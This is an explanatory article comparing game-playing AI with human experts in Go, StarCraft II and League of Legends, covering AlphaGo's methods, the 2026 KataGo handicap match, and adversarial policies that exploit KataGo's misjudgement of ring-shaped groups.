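# Game-playing AI against human experts: strategy and speed in Go, StarCraft and League of Legends

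## What does each game ask of a player?

Game-playing AI research builds programs to play games and usually measures them against the best human players. For decades it focused mainly on board games such as chess and Go. Researchers have since moved on to competitive video games, which people play in real time with a mouse and keyboard. Full-time professionals compete in these games, and the prize pool for the 2019 championship of one of them, Dota 2, passed $35 million, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021).

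A Go player wins by making better decisions. In StarCraft and League of Legends, players also need fast and accurate hands, so a program that beats a person may have made better decisions, clicked faster, or both. Judging how much each contributed requires some knowledge of how a match is played.

### Three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few points for moving second. Both players can see the whole board. Tournament games are timed, but players can spend several minutes on one move, and placing a stone quickly or neatly gives no advantage. Playing well takes years of training, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) notes that China, Korea and Japan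 have dedicated Go schools.

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time strategy game (RTS) in which players build economies and armies at the same time, without turns. Competitive matches are usually one against one. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe four steps to a win: gather resources, construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. In practice, the losing player usually concedes before the last building falls. A match can take a few minutes or an hour. Players view one part of the map at a time through a movable camera, along with a small overview map, and typically see enemy units only near their own. To find out what the opponent is building, they send a unit to look, which they call scouting. The game keeps running while they do all this, updating 22.4 times a second at its fast setting.

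League of Legends, made by Riot Games, is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). Two teams of five play on one map, and each player controls one character, called a champion, for the whole match. The teams pick their champions before the match in a phase called the draft. To win, a team must destroy the Nexus, a structure in the enemy base. Three lanes connect the bases. Defensive turrets block each lane, and small computer-controlled soldiers called minions march along it. The jungle between the lanes contains neutral monsters, and the strongest, Baron Nashor, gives the team that kills it a large boost. Champions grow stronger with experience and with items that players buy for gold. Riot Games' beginner's guide, *Welcome to the Rift*, lists five abilities for most champions, plus two extra spells. One ability is passive and works by itself, but the player has to time the others, and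 aim many of them, while moving around the map. Valve's Dota 2 and Tencent's Honor of Kings have the same basic design, but call their characters heroes.

All four video games have hidden information, meaning facts about the game that one side cannot see. It usually comes from "fog of war", which covers the parts of the map where a side has no units or buildings. In the MOBAs, teammates share what they see. The camera also limits what a player sees, so a StarCraft player may have a unit standing next to an enemy army and still miss the army because the camera is on the other side of the map. Scouting reveals what the fog hides, but noticing what is off camera depends on the player's attention.

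### How the games compare

| | Go | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | Honor of Kings | League of Legends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns or real time | Turns | Real time | Real time | Real time | Real time |
| What a side sees | Whole board | Area near its own units and buildings | Area near the team's units and buildings | Area near the team's units and buildings | Area near the team's units and buildings |
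| Players per side | 1 | 1 in the standard format | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choices per decision | About 250 | About 10²⁶ | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 10 kinds of action, then a target and a direction | No standard count |
| Decisions per match | About 150, both players together | Thousands | About 20,000 per hero | Up to about 20,000 | No standard count |
| Rule changes | Core rules stable for centuries | Occasional balance updates, changing maps | Updates from time to time | Regular updates | 24 updates planned for 2026 |

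The two rows of counts need some caution, because for a video game they depend on how one divides up the player's controls. Vinyals and colleagues put the choices in StarCraft II at roughly 10⁸ in 2017, when they modelled a person pointing and clicking on a screen. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gave 10²⁶ for the same game, because it counted orders to any subset of a player's units. The Dota 2 range comes from the interface of one program, which picked an action on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second. It therefore made 450 decisions a minute for some 45 minutes, many more than a person makes.

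Frames and decisions are also easy to confuse. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists about 81,000 steps for Dota 2 and 14,400 for StarCraft II. These are almost certainly frames, since 45 minutes at 30 frames a second is exactly 81,000, and 15 minutes of StarCraft at its normal speed of 16 updates a second is exactly 14,400. The figure of 20,000 for Honor of Kings may also be a frame count.

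Writers often multiply the number of choices at each move to estimate how many sequences of play a game allows. With 250 choices at each of 150 moves, Go has about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper from Tencent, compares this with 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a game like Honor of Kings. The comparison overstates the gap in difficulty, because many of the options in a MOBA are nearly identical, such as walking to one spot or to another right beside it, while the choice between two neighbouring points on a Go board can decide a game.

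The last row matters for any player, human or machine, who wants to stay good at a game. A patch is an update by the publisher that changes the rules, characters or maps. Riot's schedule for League, as reported by Xu in *LoL Patch Schedule for 2026*, has about one patch every two weeks. League had 17 champions at launch and 171 by September 2025, according to *LeagueBot* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2026), a study of novice players. Insider Gaming reported that the 173rd, Locke, arrived in June 2026 and was the only new champion that year. Riot Games' *League of Legends Patch 26.13 Notes*, which introduced him, also announced balance changes to many older champions. Even Riot's beginner's guide includes a warning that some of its details may be out of date.

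A larger pool of characters also allows more possible drafts. The Tencent paper counts 213,610,453,056 ways to choose ten different heroes from a pool of 40 and split them into two teams of five. The same calculation for 173 champions gives more than 10¹⁸.

### Strategy and execution

Strategy means deciding what to aim for, which involves planning, using resources, timing and reading the opponent. Execution means carrying out those decisions quickly and exactly with mouse and keyboard. In StarCraft II, spending early income on a second base instead of an army is a strategic choice, while pulling each wounded soldier out of a fight just before it dies, as the others keep shooting, is a matter of execution. In League of Legends, a team's strategy might be to give up a turret on one side of the map so that all five players can kill Baron Nashor on the other. Players then need good execution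 to sidestep enemy spells in the fight that follows.

Players call strategy "macro" and execution "micro" or "mechanics", but usage varies. Sc2gears' *APM Types*, the manual page of a program that analyses recorded StarCraft II matches, classifies a command as macro if it spends or frees up resources. Ordering a new soldier therefore counts as macro, although the player has already made the decision and only has to press the key.

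Strategy and speed are hard to separate because a plan's value depends on how well the player can carry it out. Suppose a StarCraft player can launch one big attack, which wins half the time at any speed, or two attacks at once on opposite ends of the map. The double attack wins 65% of the time for a player who can manage 250 useful commands a minute and 35% for one who can manage 150. The faster player should choose the double attack and the slower player the single one. If both do so, their judgment is equally good, yet a spectator would probably call the faster player the better strategist. A faster player can do anything a slower one can, so extra speed can only add workable plans.

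Speed can also make up for other disadvantages. Korzekwa (2019) points out in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that an outnumbered StarCraft player can often win a battle through better control of individual units. He thinks speed can partly make up for poor strategy, and good strategy for a lack of speed, but that nobody knows by how much. Speed also takes attention, and Weber (2011) warned in *APM is not everything in StarCraft* that players who concentrate too hard on controlling their units may fall behind in their economy. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) argued that Blizzard designed StarCraft around the physical limits of human players, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game.

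### Measuring speed

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands issued in a minute. According to Vinyals and colleagues' 2017 paper, people typically play at 30 to 300 APM, APM rises roughly with skill, and professionals often spike above 500.

Many of those commands do nothing. Players tap keys to keep their fingers warm, or click the same spot five times. Effective APM leaves out repeated and empty commands, which Sc2gears identifies with fixed rules. For example, it discards an order that the player cancels within about 0.83 seconds, and a move command that the player replaces with another within about 0.42 seconds. A player with 300 APM and 240 effective APM has a redundancy of 20%. The human players Vinyals and colleagues measured in 2019 averaged between 165 and 205 effective actions a minute, depending on which of StarCraft's three races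 they played.

Comparing figures from different sources is risky because APM has no standard definition, according to *Actions per Minute* on Liquipedia, an encyclopedia maintained by esports fans. StarCraft II has also had its own clock, which runs about 1.4 times as fast as a real one, so 200 actions per real minute become roughly 145 per game minute. Averages also don't show when players issue commands. Korzekwa examined recordings of 15 matches between professionals and found that their fastest five-second bursts, around 550 to 600 APM, mostly fell outside combat, where holding down one key can order a whole batch of units. In battle, where each click needs aim, the players peaked at around 200 to 350 APM.

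Reaction time is the delay between an event appearing and the player's response to it. People take roughly a quarter of a second, or seven to eight frames of Dota 2, to respond to a simple visual signal, and longer when they have to choose between responses. Reaction time is separate from APM, because a player can rapidly issue commands from a plan made ten seconds ago and still be slow to notice an ambush.

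### How programs learn and how ratings work

Many of the programs that play these games learn through self-play, improving by playing copies or earlier versions of themselves. They usually train one or two neural networks. A policy network takes in what the player has observed and gives a probability to each possible action. In Go it might put 30% on one point, 20% on another and almost nothing on most of the rest. A value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. It does the job of what Plaat calls the evaluation function, the part of older chess programs that scored each position.

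To say how strong a player is, human or machine, researchers often use Elo ratings, a system that came from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If player A has rating A and player B has rating B, the probability that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

In games that allow draws, P is the expected score, with a draw worth half a point. A player rated 1,700 who meets one rated 1,500 has B − A = −200, so P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and an upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does. Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, ranks StarCraft II players by a similar number, the Match Making Rating, and sorts them into seven leagues from Bronze to Grandmaster.

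Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful. In their 2019 tests, Vinyals and colleagues assigned a rating of zero to a program that never acts, so a rating of 1,500 on their scale can't be compared with 1,500 in chess. The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength, but StarCraft strategies can form a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If these results never vary, all three end up with about the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match between any two of them.

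## How did AI overtake the best Go players?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by looking many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with an evaluation function that experts had tuned. The same approach failed in Go, which has about 250 legal moves a turn compared with about 35 in chess. Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go either, because the worth of a stone may depend on a fight that starts fifty moves later.

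In 2006 researchers found a partial way around this with Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search looks ahead by simulating possible continuations from the current position. The Monte Carlo version judged a position by playing random moves from there to the end of the game many times and counting how often each side won. According to Plaat, Go programs then stalled for years around the level of a strong amateur, and experts thought a program that could match the best professionals was at least ten years away. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, reached that level in March 2016.

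### How AlphaGo learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that combined tree search with policy networks and a value network.

The team first trained a policy network to predict the human's next move in 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an online server. On positions outside its training data, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time, while earlier programs had reached 44%.

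The team then had this network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. The resulting network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) recounts that it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before every move, while the network chose its moves without simulating any.

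The value network was trained last, on another 30 million positions, each labelled with the winner of its game. The team took only one position from each self-play game, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. When the network trained on whole games, it memorised the results and judged new positions badly.

The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

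### How the search picks a move

AlphaGo uses a search to check its networks' initial judgments. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running thousands of short simulations. Each simulation follows a path of moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not examined, adds that position to the tree, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update every move along the path. AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most often.

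The important part is how a simulation decides which move to follow. In AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, each available move a gets a score, and the simulation follows the highest:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second is a bonus that grows with the prior and shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

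Suppose the search has run 100 simulations and split them between two moves, with c set to 1 and values written as chances of winning. Move A has 80 visits, an average value of 0.55 and a prior of 0.30. Move B has 20 visits, an average value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.20. Since √100 is 10, the scores are

A: 0.55 + 0.30 × 10 / 81 = 0.587

B: 0.50 + 0.20 × 10 / 21 = 0.595

The next simulation follows B, although A has the higher average, because the search has examined B much less. If the new position has a value of only 0.30, B's average falls to 0.490 and its score to 0.582, and the search goes back to A. If the value is 0.80, B's score rises to 0.606 and the search visits it again. The search therefore gives more and more simulations to moves that keep producing good positions and drops those that only looked good at first.

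The 2016 program used a slightly different bonus, and its value estimate averaged the value network's output with the result of playing the game to the end using a simple, fast policy. It took its priors from the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. The team presumed that the imitation network gave the search a better range of candidates because it spread its probability over more moves.

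### The matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, in five games in Seoul in March 2016, according to Fortune (2016). It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

The first of two famous moves from the match was AlphaGo's 37th in game two, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where conventional teaching favored the third or fourth. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later called the program creative.

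The selection rule explains move 37 more simply. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets almost no bonus. On the scale of the example above, an untried move would get 0.004 after 1,600 simulations. It can become the most visited move only if the positions that follow it keep getting good evaluations. ASCII.jp's Japanese essay *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？* argues that people wrongly describe move 37 as machine intuition when it came from comparing continuations, and a core member of the AlphaGo team makes the same point in it.

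The other was Lee's 78th move in game four, a stone wedged between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. DeepMind also put the odds of this move at 1 in 10,000. That probably explains why it worked, because the search spends few simulations on a reply with such a low prior and hardly examines what comes next. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reported during the game that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chances was around 70% on move 79 and collapsed only on move 87. Lee wrote in a later memoir, as summarised in Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, that he chose the move to cause a calculation error and would not have played it against a person. He felt that he had cheated, played normally in game five, and lost.

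In early 2017 a stronger version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row, many against leading professionals. That May it beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but this understates AlphaGo's advantage. AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by any margin equally, so once ahead it gave up points for safety.

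### Learning from self-play alone

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from games against itself, starting with a network that played at random. One network replaced the earlier two, giving both move probabilities and a value, and the program no longer used quick playouts.

For every move of a self-play game the program ran 1,600 simulations, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, and recorded how the search had divided its visits. When the game ended it also recorded the winner. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

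(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the value that the network had predicted. π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network had given it. Suppose the network gave a move 20% and the search put 45% of its visits there. Training pushes the network's probability towards 45%, so the next search starts from a better first impression and can look further along the good lines. Search improves the network, and the better network improves the search.

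After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Google DeepMind (2017) announced the result that October. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day of training.

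AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero accepted a new network only after it beat the previous best in a test match. AlphaZero dropped that check and always generated games with its newest network, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In a 1,000-game chess match with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

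In Go, both players can see the whole position, which the AI's search needs as its starting point. Games with hidden information therefore need a different kind of search.

Self-play may not need search during training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program called QZero to learn directly how good each move is, without looking ahead. After five months of training on seven graphics chips, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. That is still far below AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used many times the hardware.

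### How much came from looking ahead?

Hand speed doesn't matter in Go. In Seoul, DeepMind researcher Aja Huang read AlphaGo's moves off a screen and placed the stones. Computing speed matters because a faster machine can run more simulations in the same thinking time. The 2015 program ran either on one machine with 8 graphics chips or on a network of machines with 176, and the larger version won 77% of its games against the smaller one.

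DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero without search, having it play the network's most probable move. This separates what the network has learned from what the program gains by looking ahead. DeepMind estimated these Elo ratings from games with five seconds per move, and used the results against Fan and Lee to tie the scale to human players.

| Version | Trained on human games | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
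|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 48 TPUs (Google's AI chips) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | One look at each position | 3,055 |

The network alone, with no look-ahead, is rated 89 Elo points below the version that beat Fan, which gives it about a 37% chance of winning a game between them. That is professional strength, but well short of the best humans. World Economic Forum (2017) gives Ke Jie's rating at the time as about 3,700. If the two rating scales are comparable, the network would have about a 2% chance against him.

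Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. The formula isn't reliable for gaps this large, but the difference is clearly huge. The network's learned judgement was enough to reach professional level, and several seconds of search per move took the program far beyond any human player.

Computing power doesn't explain the progress from one version to the next, however. AlphaGo Master ran on a twelfth as many chips as the version that beat Lee, yet it is rated 1,100 points higher because its better network wastes fewer simulations on bad moves and judges positions more accurately.

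### KataGo and the 2026 handicap match

DeepMind never released AlphaGo. Professionals now study with free programs, and the leading one is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019. It learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, but with far less computing power. Wu reported that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips, whereas ELF had needed thousands.

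In July 2026, ten years after the Lee match, the Korea Economic Daily and the publisher of a maths textbook staged three games in Seoul between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player. Shin started each game with two stones already on the board. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers added a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal.

The match didn't measure KataGo at full strength. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

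Shin lost the first game. KataGo's opening moves upset a plan he had spent weeks preparing, and after a small slip at move 90 he had to gamble on killing a large group of stones, which escaped. He won the second by 4.5 points with an opening that settled a big part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the third he avoided fights and won by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that before the match most observers would have counted a single win as a success.

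The handicap makes it possible to estimate the remaining gap. The Chinese reports value Shin's head start at 17 to 18.5 points. He won two games, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, so KataGo made up about 13 points in one and 6 in the other. Shin gave up some of those points deliberately, since a player who is ahead will accept a smaller win to avoid risk, as AlphaGo did against Ke.

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. Players much weaker than Shin have beaten KataGo without one by steering the program into a rare kind of position that it evaluates incorrectly.

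### What professionals learned from the programs

Detailed records of Go games go back decades, so researchers can check whether people play better since the programs arrived. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 60 moves of professional games from 1950 to 2021, more than 5.8 million moves. The researchers used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They then subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100 to score the human's move. If KataGo's move led to a 52% chance and the human's to 47%, the human's move scored 95.

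The average score stayed almost flat for 66 years and then climbed after 2016. The study also measured novelty by finding the point in each game where the sequence of moves first departed from every earlier game on record. This point should come later over time as more games are recorded, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier.

Novel moves also improved. Before the programs arrived, the move that broke with precedent scored on average 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Novel moves then improved by 1.11 points and ordinary moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.10 points.

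Memorising the computer's openings surely helps players in the first few moves, but it can't account for all of their improvement. When the researchers removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games have left all recorded play by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just deviated from the computer's line also improved. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the record, dated just before 2016, hardly changed the trend in novelty.

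The effect of this improvement on results is less clear. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), written by a competitive Go player, argues that the study's own data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. However, each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points a move adds up to about 18 points by move 60 against an opponent who still plays to the old standard. That figure assumes KataGo's level of play for the rest of the game, and a human who makes more mistakes would convert less of the gain into wins. The improvement in openings seems real, but its effect on results is probably smaller than 18 points.

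The study did not compare professionals who used the programs with professionals who didn't. Decision quality had long been flat before 2016, which makes a coincidence unlikely, but the researchers leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar pattern in 749,190 professional moves from around the release of an AI Go program. Move quality rose most early in the game, when uncertainty is highest, and players' choices moved closer to the program's.

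Shin Jin-seo is the extreme case of a player learning from AI. Yangcheng Evening News reported that he works with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5% of his moves match its suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. The 40% match rate in the study by Shin and colleagues covers only openings, so it isn't comparable.

Accounts differ on which professionals have gained most from Go programs. In a lecture for the tenth anniversary of his AlphaGo match, Lee Sedol said the programs had widened the gap in skill because the top players make better use of them, according to the Seoul Shinmun report *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). Choi and colleagues found larger gains among less skilled professionals. Both could be right if weaker players copied the easy lessons first and the best players kept learning afterwards, but nobody has tested that. In his memoir, Lee calls the programs' overall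 effect on Go negative.

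## Can people still beat superhuman Go programs?

People can still beat superhuman Go programs, though not by playing better Go. Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to win his match against KataGo in 2026. More than three years earlier, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won, using a trick that another program had discovered.

A superhuman program beats the best humans in ordinary matches, but that doesn't make it unbeatable.

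### Training an opponent for one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy, a program that learns to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. Their target was the strongest KataGo network of 2022. The attacker could run that network on any position and get its move probabilities and its estimate of who was winning, as can anyone who downloads KataGo. It had no access to the network's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it never learned from its losses.

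The attacker learned much as KataGo does, but it played against a fixed version of KataGo instead of copies of itself. It trained only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The team also changed the attacker's search. When a program looks ahead in self-play, its own network supplies the moves for both sides, so the search assumes an opponent about as good as the program itself. The attacker's search instead took KataGo's moves from KataGo's network. Suppose a trap gives the attacker a 5% chance of winning if KataGo answers correctly and 95% if it doesn't, and KataGo's network picks the correct answer only 10% of the time. An ordinary search assumes KataGo will answer correctly and values the trap at about 5%. The attacker's search values it at 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 95% = 86%, so the attacker sets the trap.

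An attacking network that starts out playing at random would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very little. The team therefore trained it first against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat KataGo's 2022 network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 simulations a move.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. KataGo passed with such stones still on the board, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated that it would win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by 86 when the attacker passed. The attack failed once KataGo ran 32 simulations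 a move. The team also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost every game against that version.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo. It found a much stronger exploit, the cyclic attack, which also beat KataGo without the repair. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo did not search, 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 simulations a move, 82% of 50 games at a million, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. They estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans at about 128 simulations a move. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker used 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

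### Average and worst-case strength

The cyclic attacker plays Go at a novice level. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, also includes his two wins over the passing attacker, each by more than 250 points.

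KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent a loop like this. By the Elo formula, a player who wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo should be rated about 620 points above it, which would put it far above every human.

A rating describes average strength, meaning results against the opponents that a player normally meets. Worst-case strength is the result against whichever opponent is best suited to beat that player. Game theorists measure it with exploitability. White's bonus in Go includes half a point, which rules out draws, so a perfect player who alternated colours would win at least half its games against anyone. For any other player,

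exploitability = win rate of its best possible opponent − 50%

Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, but each successful attacker sets a minimum. On a scale from 0 to 50 percentage points, KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 at 4,096 simulations and at least 22 at ten million.

### How the cyclic attack works

A group of stones in Go is safe if the opponent can never fill all the empty points next to it. Such a group usually encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. A group without two eyes must connect to a safe group or capture some of the stones around it.

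The cyclic attack gets KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole ring. In one game the team analysed, the attacker played White and made poor moves from the start. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. A good player would count these stones as dead, because Black could easily surround them. White played most of its other stones near the edges and let Black dominate the centre.

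Black's stones closed around the square and joined into a ring. From move 74, White slowly built a wider circle outside it over more than 100 moves, so that Black's ring had enemy stones both inside and outside. KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the ring with a straightforward move at any time until move 189. A player with only a few months' experience might have found that move, but KataGo didn't, and White's capture of the ring decided the game.

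KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of such a game and often collapsed one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like it have trouble evaluating groups that loop back on themselves, which are very rare in normal play. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so if it doesn't tend to build and attack rings, its training includes almost no examples of these fights.

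Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring was responsible. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, leaving the score, the safety of every group and the best next moves practically unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in two or three of the 256 channels (sets of values covering the whole board) in layer 26.

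### Beating KataGo by hand

Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games, and could use it without a computer's help during play. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur rank. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that the team did not help run and that was the strongest bot then available on KGS. He also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

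Pelrine first places a small group for KataGo to surround, which creates the ring. He then surrounds the ring and makes its capture certain before KataGo defends it. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he also distracted the program with moves elsewhere. In a game against KataGo running 100,000 simulations a move, he had the inner group ready by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

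The attack also works on programs the attacker never trained against. Without adjustment, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Pelrine adapted better and beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 simulations a move. Other people have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Tencent's FineArt and Sai.

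PC Gamer reported that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo, overlooking these games. Shin won differently, by protecting his head start. 羊城晚报 observed during his match that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its human opponent assumes it has already worked out an answer. Professionals therefore avoid fights with programs. This caution is sensible in most positions, but in the cyclic attack the program leaves the ring undefended because it has misjudged the danger.

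### Attempts to fix the weakness

Wu began patching KataGo in December 2022. He picked positions from the attacker's games, added variations by hand, and started about one in 1,250 self-play games from one of these positions. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the patched networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

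Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They wanted a program that doesn't lose games through blunders a human would avoid, and that an attacker needs a lot of computing power to beat. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and with figures from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

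| Program under attack | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
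| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, by a new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Wu's patch made attacks harder, but KataGo still had the weakness in May 2024, about 17 months after he introduced the patch. In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently set to take one back. The rules of Go forbid moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's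 input marks every move the rule forbids.

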